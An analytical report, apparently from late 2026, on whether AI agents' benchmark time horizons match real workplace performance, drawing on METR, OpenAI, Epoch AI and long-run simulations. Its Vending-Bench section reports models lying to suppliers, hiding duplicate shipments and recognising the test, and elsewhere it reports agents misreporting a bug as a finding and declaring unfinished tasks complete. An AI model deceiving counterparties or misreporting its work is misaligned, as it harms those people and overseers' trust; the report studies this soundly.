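Anthropic found a similar fault in Mythos 5.2 when teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's report on the model. Graders estimated that producing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without it. Yet no submitted report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic considers the model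 highly capable at reviewing literature and running analyses, but describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing studies with only a shallow connection to the problem and overrating the novelty of small variations on earlier work.

### The case that judgment is improving too

People who expect the limit to keep moving can accept nearly all these results and still doubt that judgment will remain an exception. In a year, METR's description of models' evaluation designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. If next year's models improve as much, some of their designs may be useful. The training explanation doesn't rule this out, because skills learned on checkable tasks may partly carry over to other tasks. Newsroom America identifies how far they carry over as the central question.

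Human disagreement also complicates the comparison. On *TASTE*, people would match the labels only 77% of the time, even though the researchers had discussed their differences and Baig and colleagues had removed the less confident labels. Agreement is probably lower on ordinary proposals, so some of what looks like bad judgment in a model may be a minority opinion. The results for human raters on philosophical arguments are more reassuring. In one example, four raters gave a critique of approval voting strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores lay between 0.27 and 0.35. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

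Showing that the gap is growing is harder than showing that it exists. One side is measured in hours of human work and the other by verdicts such as "borderline", so, as Gregory Lewis's argument about units implies, no common scale can show which side moved further. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The strongest evidence against the judgment view comes from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz takes METR's investigation there to show that progress has roughly doubled in speed, with no observed bottleneck to further acceleration. If human judgment were holding research back, one would expect signs of it by now. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the doubling refers to models' capabilities on well-specified tasks, where everyone agrees progress is fast. METR's *Independent Assessment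 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A twofold speed-up is also weak evidence against the view that people still supply the judgment. Suppose people's judgment took up a share *j* of research time before AI, and AI can't speed it up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go at most 1/*j* times as fast. Research could therefore double in speed with *j* as high as a half, and triple, which is about the top of METR's range, with *j* as high as a third. If research at Anthropic went ten times as fast with people still making the same decisions at the same pace, those decisions could have taken at most a tenth of the original time.

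## Do benchmark results carry over to real work?

METR estimated in November 2026 that the best AI models can complete about half of software tasks that take a person a working week. OpenAI reported the same month that its own researchers had given its agents tasks in October that would take a person four to eight hours, and that the agents had completed only 35% of them without human help. These figures can both be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them, whereas researchers hand over whatever they need done that day.

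People who extrapolate METR's trend generally expect real work to follow it, perhaps with a delay. Critics think the trend leaves out most of what makes real work hard. METR is closer to the critics than many people who share its chart are. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than economically valuable work, and in its first time-horizon study, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

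OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the work that the company's research staff gave to coding agents from January onwards. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the remaining tasks probably resemble a benchmark more than the excluded ones do.

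Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months of the study still involved at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figures suggest that "under human direction" is an important part of that definition.

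A sequel with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, looks at where the agents' performance remains uneven. It uses an updated method and reports how often agents succeeded without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
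| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task affected success more than its length did. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A single time horizon for "research at OpenAI" would average across these different kinds of work.

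Counting only unaided successes makes the agents look weaker than they are in use. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, but also to save time or change the request. If more than half of successes on the longer tasks still involved an intervention in October, the 35% unaided success rate would correspond to a total success rate, with or without help, above 70%. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. This higher rate may be why researchers value agents that so often fail to finish alone. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

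In the September report, OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, while technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably over the period. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

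That last result is weak evidence that people still supply the judgment, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines, so agents could make many of the important decisions and still use almost no tokens on them. The interviews are more direct evidence, since researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

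The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI itself cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the work to half, overall success would still rise from 30% to 52%. The real mix did shift towards monitoring during the year, which may explain part of the increase.

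Giving agents harder tasks over time can also hide their progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use Codex, mostly outside OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If OpenAI's researchers also became more ambitious, they may have delegated harder tasks within each time band, in which case the agents improved more than the table suggests.

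### Naam's comparison

The best-known use of these figures is a critique by the writer Ramez Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). It compares benchmark-based time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and from Google, which published its own in the Gemini 4 Argon model card. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

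Naam's benchmark figures come from estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's data with the estimate for the corresponding model. A second comparison uses the best models available from any company on 1 September. It gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

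Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the first comparison used the same internal figures, the matched benchmark estimates were 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

Twelve minutes is surprisingly short for agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Treat every task as if it had the middle length of its band on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours for the first band and 5.7 for the second. METR's formula has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points:

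| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. But the result suggests that the low number comes from OpenAI's data rather than an arithmetic error.

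The conclusion also depends on which success rate is used. At a 50% success rate, the internal horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but still very fast. At 80%, the horizon barely grew. Naam uses the 80% figures to argue that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening, and says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. Using the 50% figures, someone could reasonably say that the same agents are behind the trend but still following it.

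Whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening matters more for forecasts than its current size. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and horizons on real work stay 33 times shorter, real work is five doublings behind, or about 18 months, which is a short delay for anyone planning a decade ahead. If the factor keeps growing, the delay grows too, and adding a fixed number of months will not correct the forecast.

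### Objections to the comparison

Naam's post discusses three objections: the Epoch index may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some real tasks are impossible.

The first objection weakens the case for the larger ratios. METR's November figure is a 50% horizon of 40 hours. That implies an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 13 hours on Ord's half-life model. Naam's 26.7 hours is at least twice as long as either, even though it refers to models available more than two months earlier. The matched estimate of 6.6 hours is between four and 13 hours, so the ratio of 33 is easier to defend than the ratio of 133.

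The index also mixes different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra's lead comes from mathematics, where it scores 170. On software it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. An estimate of Astra's software time horizon based on its overall score could therefore be too high. Still, even when compared directly, METR's implied 4 to 13 hours is 20 to 65 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

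The objection about Anthropic does little to weaken the matched comparison, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's models, but it could matter for claims about the whole industry. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures. The nearest equivalent is an index, described by The Rundown AI, in which Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The 26% figure can't be converted into a success rate, so the objection remains open.

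Impossible tasks could greatly distort the comparison. A researcher might ask an agent to double the speed of code that is already as fast as the hardware allows, or to explain a crash that left no logs. METR's suite should contain few such tasks, because a person has usually completed each one. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and an ordinary one would fall short of 80% at every task length.

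If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise the October success rates to 58% and 44%. The same two-point calculation as before would then give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about ninefold. The true share of impossible tasks could be much smaller, especially since OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. But impossible tasks affect an 80% horizon so much that comparing two such horizons is risky unless both sets of tasks have been checked in the same way.

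### Thirty times shorter, or half as often

The gap looks much smaller when measured in success rates. If the best models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the slope METR found for Opus 4.6 (β = 0.6), then by METR's formula they would succeed at 83% of tasks in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour band and 76% in the four-to-eight-hour band. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% and 35%, roughly half the predicted rates.

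"A thirtieth of the horizon" and "half the success rate" can describe the same agents because success rates on METR's curve fall slowly as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on this curve is four hours. If a reviewer rejected just one in ten of the results that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task, that horizon would fall to 75 minutes. Naam's ratio therefore means that anyone who needs 80% reliability can hand over only far shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests, not that agents are thirty times less useful at work than on benchmarks.

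### Work that passes the tests and still gets rejected

METR (2026) studied code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software projects. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. Roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests were ones the projects' maintainers would not have merged into the main version of the code.

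According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes and accepted them at a rate 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers also reject some good changes, so METR had them review human-written ones too and adjusted for how often they rejected those. Even after this adjustment, the agents did about half as well as their benchmark scores implied.

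Maintainers' stricter standards explain only some of the rejections. The news site The Decoder reports that many of the rejected changes had fundamental functional errors, in which the agent hadn't fixed the underlying problem. The tests missed these bugs, which is a measurement error, and users would have been unhappy with the results too. Other changes were poorly written or broke unrelated code.

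The agents had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again, so METR doesn't interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only a sentence of feedback. The study also found weaker evidence that quality, as maintainers judge it, has been improving more slowly than benchmark scores, which would support Naam's claim that the gap is growing.

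METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found the same kind of problem when agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it was, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor general quality. METR cautioned on the forum LessWrong that the study was small and that its absolute numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously.

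Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI, which has examined faults in coding benchmarks, points out that the tests attached to a real change check that change and may fail a different solution that works equally well. Open-source contributors also settle many details in long conversations, so the written description of a problem doesn't always match what the tests require. These errors lower benchmark scores, so correcting them would widen the gap between benchmarks and real work.

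Both METR studies used models that companies have since replaced. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that grades each change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%, so even the top model still failed this standard about half the time. The tasks differ from SWE-bench's, so the score can't show whether the old gap has narrowed.

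### Epoch AI's own jobs, and freelance projects

Epoch AI took the most direct approach. It gave agents tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged them as it would judge an employee. Each task has a rubric listing what the result must get right. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

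Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The arithmetic of many small requirements is the same as the arithmetic of many steps. If a task has ten rubric items and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. (Real rubric items aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

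In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report would probably have passed this work, even though its main conclusion was wrong. In another task, Fable 5.1 made a graphic too cluttered to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

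A month later, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and reached the same verdict. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure Naam used. A model can therefore have the highest combined benchmark score and still be unable to take over these jobs.

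The test is biased towards failure, however. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the organisation keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for them. The share of its staff's work that Epoch AI has automated would be a better long-term measure.

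The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post quotes early results in which the best agent automated 2.5% of the work and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The reasons for failure are more useful. In about 46% of failures, the agent finished the work but fell below a professional standard, and in another 36% it produced incomplete or malformed files. A more lenient client might have accepted some of the substandard work, but hardly anyone would pay for incomplete or malformed files.

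### How much each cause could explain

Missing context makes tasks harder, because a request at work often depends on things that everyone on the team knows and nobody wrote down. In the sales project, a manager might ask an agent to correct last year's forecast without mentioning that the finance department had since changed how it counts refunds. If the files didn't mention the change, even a highly skilled agent couldn't find out about it. A colleague could explain it in one sentence, but OpenAI would count that as an intervention.

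Task times also depend on how well the person knows the project, and METR times newcomers. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some tasks from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an insider between two and eight hours. If OpenAI's estimated times assume someone who already knows the project, its four-to-eight-hour tasks involve far more work than METR's tasks with the same label.

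The table below shows how much each explanation could account for by itself. It starts from the curve used above, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β = 0.6, and makes one change at a time.

| Assumption | Predicted success, 2–4 hours | Predicted success, 4–8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's curve, unchanged | 83% | 76% |
| A fifth of real tasks are impossible | 66% | 61% |
| Outsiders take 5 times as long as insiders | 65% | 55% |
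| Outsiders take 18 times as long as insiders | 46% | 36% |
| Reviewers reject half of the results that pass tests | 42% | 38% |
| OpenAI's agents in October | 46% | 35% |

Either of two of these corrections could almost completely explain OpenAI's results on its own. Applying both in full would predict much worse performance than agents actually achieve. Even if outsiders take only five times as long, rejecting half of the passing results would lower the prediction to 33% and 28%. At least one correction must therefore be smaller for current agents at OpenAI than the older studies suggest. The correction for maintainers' standards seems a likely candidate, since a researcher who wants a script for one experiment has less reason to insist on tidy code than someone who will maintain it for years.

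The close matches in the table don't confirm either explanation. Nobody has measured the slope for OpenAI's current agents, and the contractor comparison covered only a few pieces of code. But the exercise does show that OpenAI's figures are compatible with METR's, because the same agents could produce both sets of results if people only measured the tasks differently or judged the results more strictly.

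To separate the causes, a company could collect 50 real requests from its staff and save the files as they were when each request was made. An employee who knew the project and an outside contractor would each attempt every task, to record how long each person took and identify any impossible tasks. Agents would attempt each task twice, once with the original request and once with a written brief of everything the employee knew. Reviewers would judge all the results without knowing which were by humans and which by AI, and would allow one round of corrections. For each rejection, they would record whether the work had a fault that the automatic tests missed or failed a stricter standard.

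The improvement from the written brief would measure how much missing context hurts the agents, and the two sets of human times would show how much of the gap depends on whose times are used as the baseline. METR's maintainer study already covers part of the reviewing, though without the corrections. The main expense would be the human work, which would take between 1,200 and 3,800 hours if the tasks took insiders four hours on average and outsiders 5 to 18 times as long. METR's first time-horizon paper needed a similar amount of human work, so a study of this size is feasible for a large AI company. Repeating it with new agents a year later would show whether the gap is growing.

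## Do agents stay on course over very long runs?

OpenAI's October figures cover jobs that would take a person two to eight hours, which an agent can often finish before it has much chance to go off course. Running a business for a year or rebuilding a large program takes hundreds or thousands of steps. In a run that long, an agent might abandon a working strategy, repeat a mistake it has already written down, or keep polishing one part while the rest goes undone.

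People who extrapolate the trend in time horizons expect newer models to lose direction less and less. People who stress compounding errors suspect that newer models only start to lose direction later. Both groups expect newer models to score higher on a test of fixed length, so higher scores alone can't show which group is right. For example, one agent might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing direction at every step, while another never loses it in the first 6,000 steps but has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step after that. In a 6,000-step test, the first stays on course 55% of the time and the second always does. Over 12,000 steps, the first stays on course 30% of the time and the second about 0.25% of the time. It therefore helps to know when a run went wrong as well as how it ended.

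### A simulated year with a vending machine

In the best-known test of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (2025) by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. They made each subtask very simple so that a failure would more likely come from the length of the run than from the difficulty of any one step. The agents of early 2025 often got worse as the run went on. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Vending-Bench* finding as failure loops from which models rarely recovered, and also mentions agents that invented facts or even made legal threats.

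The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent searches for suppliers, orders stock by email and moves it into the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The agent pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

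Newer models mostly earn more. The table combines the leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each figure averages five or six runs.

| Family | Average final balance, oldest model first |
| --- | --- |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |

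GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, $15,515. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could easily be noise, since Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 alone. Grok's rise from $35 is too large to be noise.

More usefully, Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of the decline that was common in 2025. The trend view predicts this, but the second imaginary agent would also look steady in a test that stopped at 6,000 steps, so the decline may still appear in longer runs. An agent can also use its tools steadily while following a poor strategy.

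Claude Fable 5.2 may have done this. It came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November about a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, made only $5,422, although it was among the strongest models at software. Neither score is good evidence that the model drifted off course.

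A model can also raise its balance by deceiving suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had never caught an earlier GPT model doing. A model that improves its balance this way hasn't necessarily become better at planning.

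### A simulated year with a startup

If an agent sets a bad price in the vending simulation, it sees the effect in the next day's sales. YC-Bench, published in April 2026, is designed to give slower feedback. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. Each turn it can accept contracts, assign staff to them and move the clock forward. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. A completed job raises the pay of everyone who worked on it by 1%, so the wage bill keeps growing. Repeated success with one client builds trust, which can cut the work on later jobs by up to half.

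About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Nobody tells the agent which clients do this, and they pay well, so it has to work out the pattern from its own failures. It also has to write what it learns in a scratchpad, because the harness otherwise keeps only the last 20 turns.

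He et al. gave 12 models three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Two more models made a profit on average, and the other seven ended below their starting capital. Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. Opus 4.6 finished one run with $750,000, so it must have averaged about $1.53 million in the other two.

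Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three runs. By turn 7 of one run, it had written two sensible rules in its scratchpad: accept a job only if the staff could finish it before the deadline, and do one job at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them.

Employees who have several jobs split their time equally among them, so an agent that takes on too many jobs at once can miss every deadline. At the midpoints of the benchmark's productivity ranges, the whole staff does about 320 units of work a day. A typical job has 800 units and a seven-day deadline, so the team could finish it in two and a half working days. If the team works on four such jobs at once, each takes ten working days and all four are late. If the agent accepts each job only after finishing the previous one, the four still take ten working days in total, but all are on time because a job's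 deadline starts running only when the agent accepts it.

Sonnet kept splitting its employees across several jobs at once. It had about seven jobs open on average, and at one point 16. Seven of the 17 jobs it failed would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. It also stopped updating its notes early in the run. The notes still listed a balance of $152,000 when the real balance had fallen to −$3,000, and a negative balance in YC-Bench means bankruptcy.

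He et al. seem right to see a gap between reasoning and execution here, but their own instructions may have contributed to it. Every model's standing prompt includes the instruction to "run multiple tasks concurrently when possible." Sonnet's rule of doing one job at a time was better, and Sonnet may have dropped it because it contradicted the prompt. Even with that instruction, accepting jobs without checking whether the staff could finish them was a mistake.

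### Early mistakes and late ones

In YC-Bench, the gap between successful and unsuccessful models was already visible by February or March, about 60 days into the year. The best models had concentrated on one or two clients and were benefiting from the trust they had built. Most of the others spread their work across many clients, and their companies slowly went broke paying wages. These companies failed late because of choices their agents made early, which looks different from an agent starting well and then losing direction.

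Gemini 3 Flash is an extreme case of an agent that never changed course. Every turn it accepted a job, assigned all eight employees, started the work and moved the clock forward. It almost never wrote notes, and it failed all 12 jobs it accepted from dishonest clients. Its consistency still helped it finish with $394,000, more than seven of the other models did, but it ended well below the top three because it failed to learn.

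Opus 4.6's weakest run comes closer to real drift. In August it accepted a job from a client on its own blacklist, and in the second half of the year it failed nine jobs from honest clients as the work became harder. So the strongest model had some of its trouble later than the weak ones did. This fits the suspicion that stronger models only postpone drift, but the evidence comes from one run.

According to He and colleagues, scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The top three models wrote in it often, but Sonnet wrote more entries per hundred turns than GLM-5 and still went bankrupt, so an agent also has to follow what it wrote. A longer memory helped only up to a point. With 30 turns of memory instead of 20, three of the four models tested did better, and GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123%. GPT-5.4 got much less work done at 30 turns, and all four models did worse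 once the memory exceeded their best length. Each setting was run only three times, so these effects are quite uncertain.

Several other groups have built similar simulations. In June, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extended the idea to a startup that runs for 500 days in a changing market, where most leading models struggled. *AutoVend* (2026), an October paper, lists benchmarks with online shops and a supermarket. Some of the newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions, which would help with the question of early and late mistakes if researchers repeat the same test on new models.

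### Exploring with hidden rules

An agent can also stay faithful to a wrong belief. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark from September 2025, tests this by hiding the rules of a small world and asking the agent to discover them by experiment. It has three worlds:

- In the first, the agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with a limited supply of energy and steps. It has to find out how each of five symbols affects its score and energy.
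- In the second, it designs pairs of five-item sequences and sees what a fixed chain of five rules turns them into, then infers the rules.
- In the third, it crossbreeds organisms that carry three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two. It has to work out how they inherit traits and which combinations are lethal.

Outside knowledge doesn't help much in UltraHorizon, since its designers made up the rules. If an agent gets the second rule wrong, it will probably misread the results of later experiments too, and each misreading can seem to confirm the earlier ones. To recover, it has to doubt a conclusion it reached a hundred steps earlier. A vending-machine agent with a bad supplier sees evidence of the problem in every invoice, but an agent in UltraHorizon may see nothing that contradicts a wrong theory until it designs an experiment that could disprove it. UltraHorizon is more than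 a year old, so its original scores are for models that companies have since replaced.

### Progress without finishing

The other large tests concern technical work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 46 tasks to do from a command line. In many of them, the agent has to repair a deliberately broken project, such as a program that detects floods in satellite images. Other tasks include playing games and reproducing experiments. The 14 October version covers 17 models, with one run per task.

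Unlike most such benchmarks, this one gives partial credit. The grader scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and the result for the whole task is the weighted average

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

where *rₖ* is the score for subtask *k* and *wₖ* is its weight. An agent that completes four of five equally weighted subtasks and does half of the fifth gets 0.9. Li and colleagues count 0.95 or more as a pass.

Grok 4.5 did best, with 13 passes, nine perfect scores and an average score of 0.51. Across all models, 6.4% of runs passed and 3.2% got a perfect score. Ten of the 17 models never got a perfect score. But only 31% of runs made essentially no progress. The remaining 63% made some progress without passing, and 90 of these scored between 0.75 and 0.95, while only 50 runs passed.

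Newer models usually passed more tasks than their predecessors. Grok 4.20 passed none and Grok 4.5 passed 13. Kimi K2.6 passed none, although it came close five times, and Kimi K2.7 Code passed three. GPT-5.4 passed one and GPT-5.5 passed seven, using about a third fewer steps. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed seven, so it was no improvement on GPT-5.5 by this measure. GLM 5.2 passed one task and GLM 5.1 passed two, but that difference is too small to mean anything. Li and colleagues tested no Claude models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and its successors.

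In 79% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues classified, the agent was still working when the 90-minute limit expired. These runs were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can do many correct steps in a row but can't budget their effort well enough to finish.

A time limit makes it hard to tell whether an agent has gone off course, because an agent that goes in circles and one that works sensibly on a six-hour job both time out after 90 minutes. The difficulty of the tasks was also set with this limit in mind, by adjusting them until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tencent's Hy3 apparently got more time, averaging 176 minutes per task, and still passed only one. Extra time was not enough for this weak model, but it might help a strong one a great deal.

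The classification may also leave out the strongest models, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers 660 failed runs, but the full results contain 732, and the difference of 72 equals the number of tasks those two models failed between them. If they are missing, the 79% figure mostly describes weaker agents.

The grading also explains some of the unfinished work. Agents can see a few simple checks, but these carry little weight. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with complications such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images. An agent can therefore fix every visible failure and still score poorly. In that case, it has kept to its goal but underestimated what the goal requires.

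This also leads to false finishes, in which an agent declares a task complete when it isn't. Agents stopped on their own in 124 of the classified runs, and in 14 of those runs they scored at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since they stopped at nearly the same point, either the models share a blind spot or the instructions don't make the last requirement clear enough.

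### Weeks of programming with an exact specification

MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding whole programs, allows far more time. Its leaderboard gives each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many tokens as the average run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench used. A 90-minute limit would have stopped Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild of gotree about a tenth of the way through, and the run would have counted as a time-out.

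Epoch AI and METR published preliminary results in April 2026 and the full benchmark in June. The agent must write its own version of an existing program, and that version must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden tests that make up about a third of the total. The agent can't use the internet, but it gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program with any input and see the output. Epoch AI uses a simple harness with compaction.

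Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, the most of any model at the June release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. This suggests that within about a year, models became able to solve more of the tasks and complete larger projects. Every model still failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The 19-day run cost $2,600 and shows that an agent can keep working for that long, which is easier than finishing.

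MirrorCode is the best public evidence that current agents can stay on course through weeks' worth of human work, but it is also about as favourable to them as a large project can be. An agent that forgets how a command should behave can run the original program to check. It can also run the visible tests at any time, so it can find a mistake before building much on it. Sonnet 4.6 had no comparable feedback in YC-Bench, where it couldn't check in March whether its choice of clients would turn out well by December. The two tests used different models, so their results can't be compared directly, but the difference in feedback seems more likely than the number of steps to explain why agents stay on course better in one kind of run than the other.

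### Simulated years, human weeks and actual days

These tests combine simulated time, human time and run length in very different proportions:

| Test | Simulated time | Human time for the same work | How long the agent ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YC-Bench | 1 year | no estimate | 3 to 70 minutes on average, depending on the model |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | no estimate | 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
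| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | none | no estimate | 89 minutes on average |
| MirrorCode, gotree | none | 2 to 17 weeks | 14 hours |
| MirrorCode, 19-day run | none | possibly months | 19 days |

In YC-Bench, an agent runs a simulated company for a year, but it may work for only an hour of actual time. The simulation is still a meaningful test, because early choices affect later ones and the agent has to remember them. But it skips every quiet period and includes only the events its designers thought of. A job that lasted a real year would also involve staff changes, software updates and customers whose needs change.

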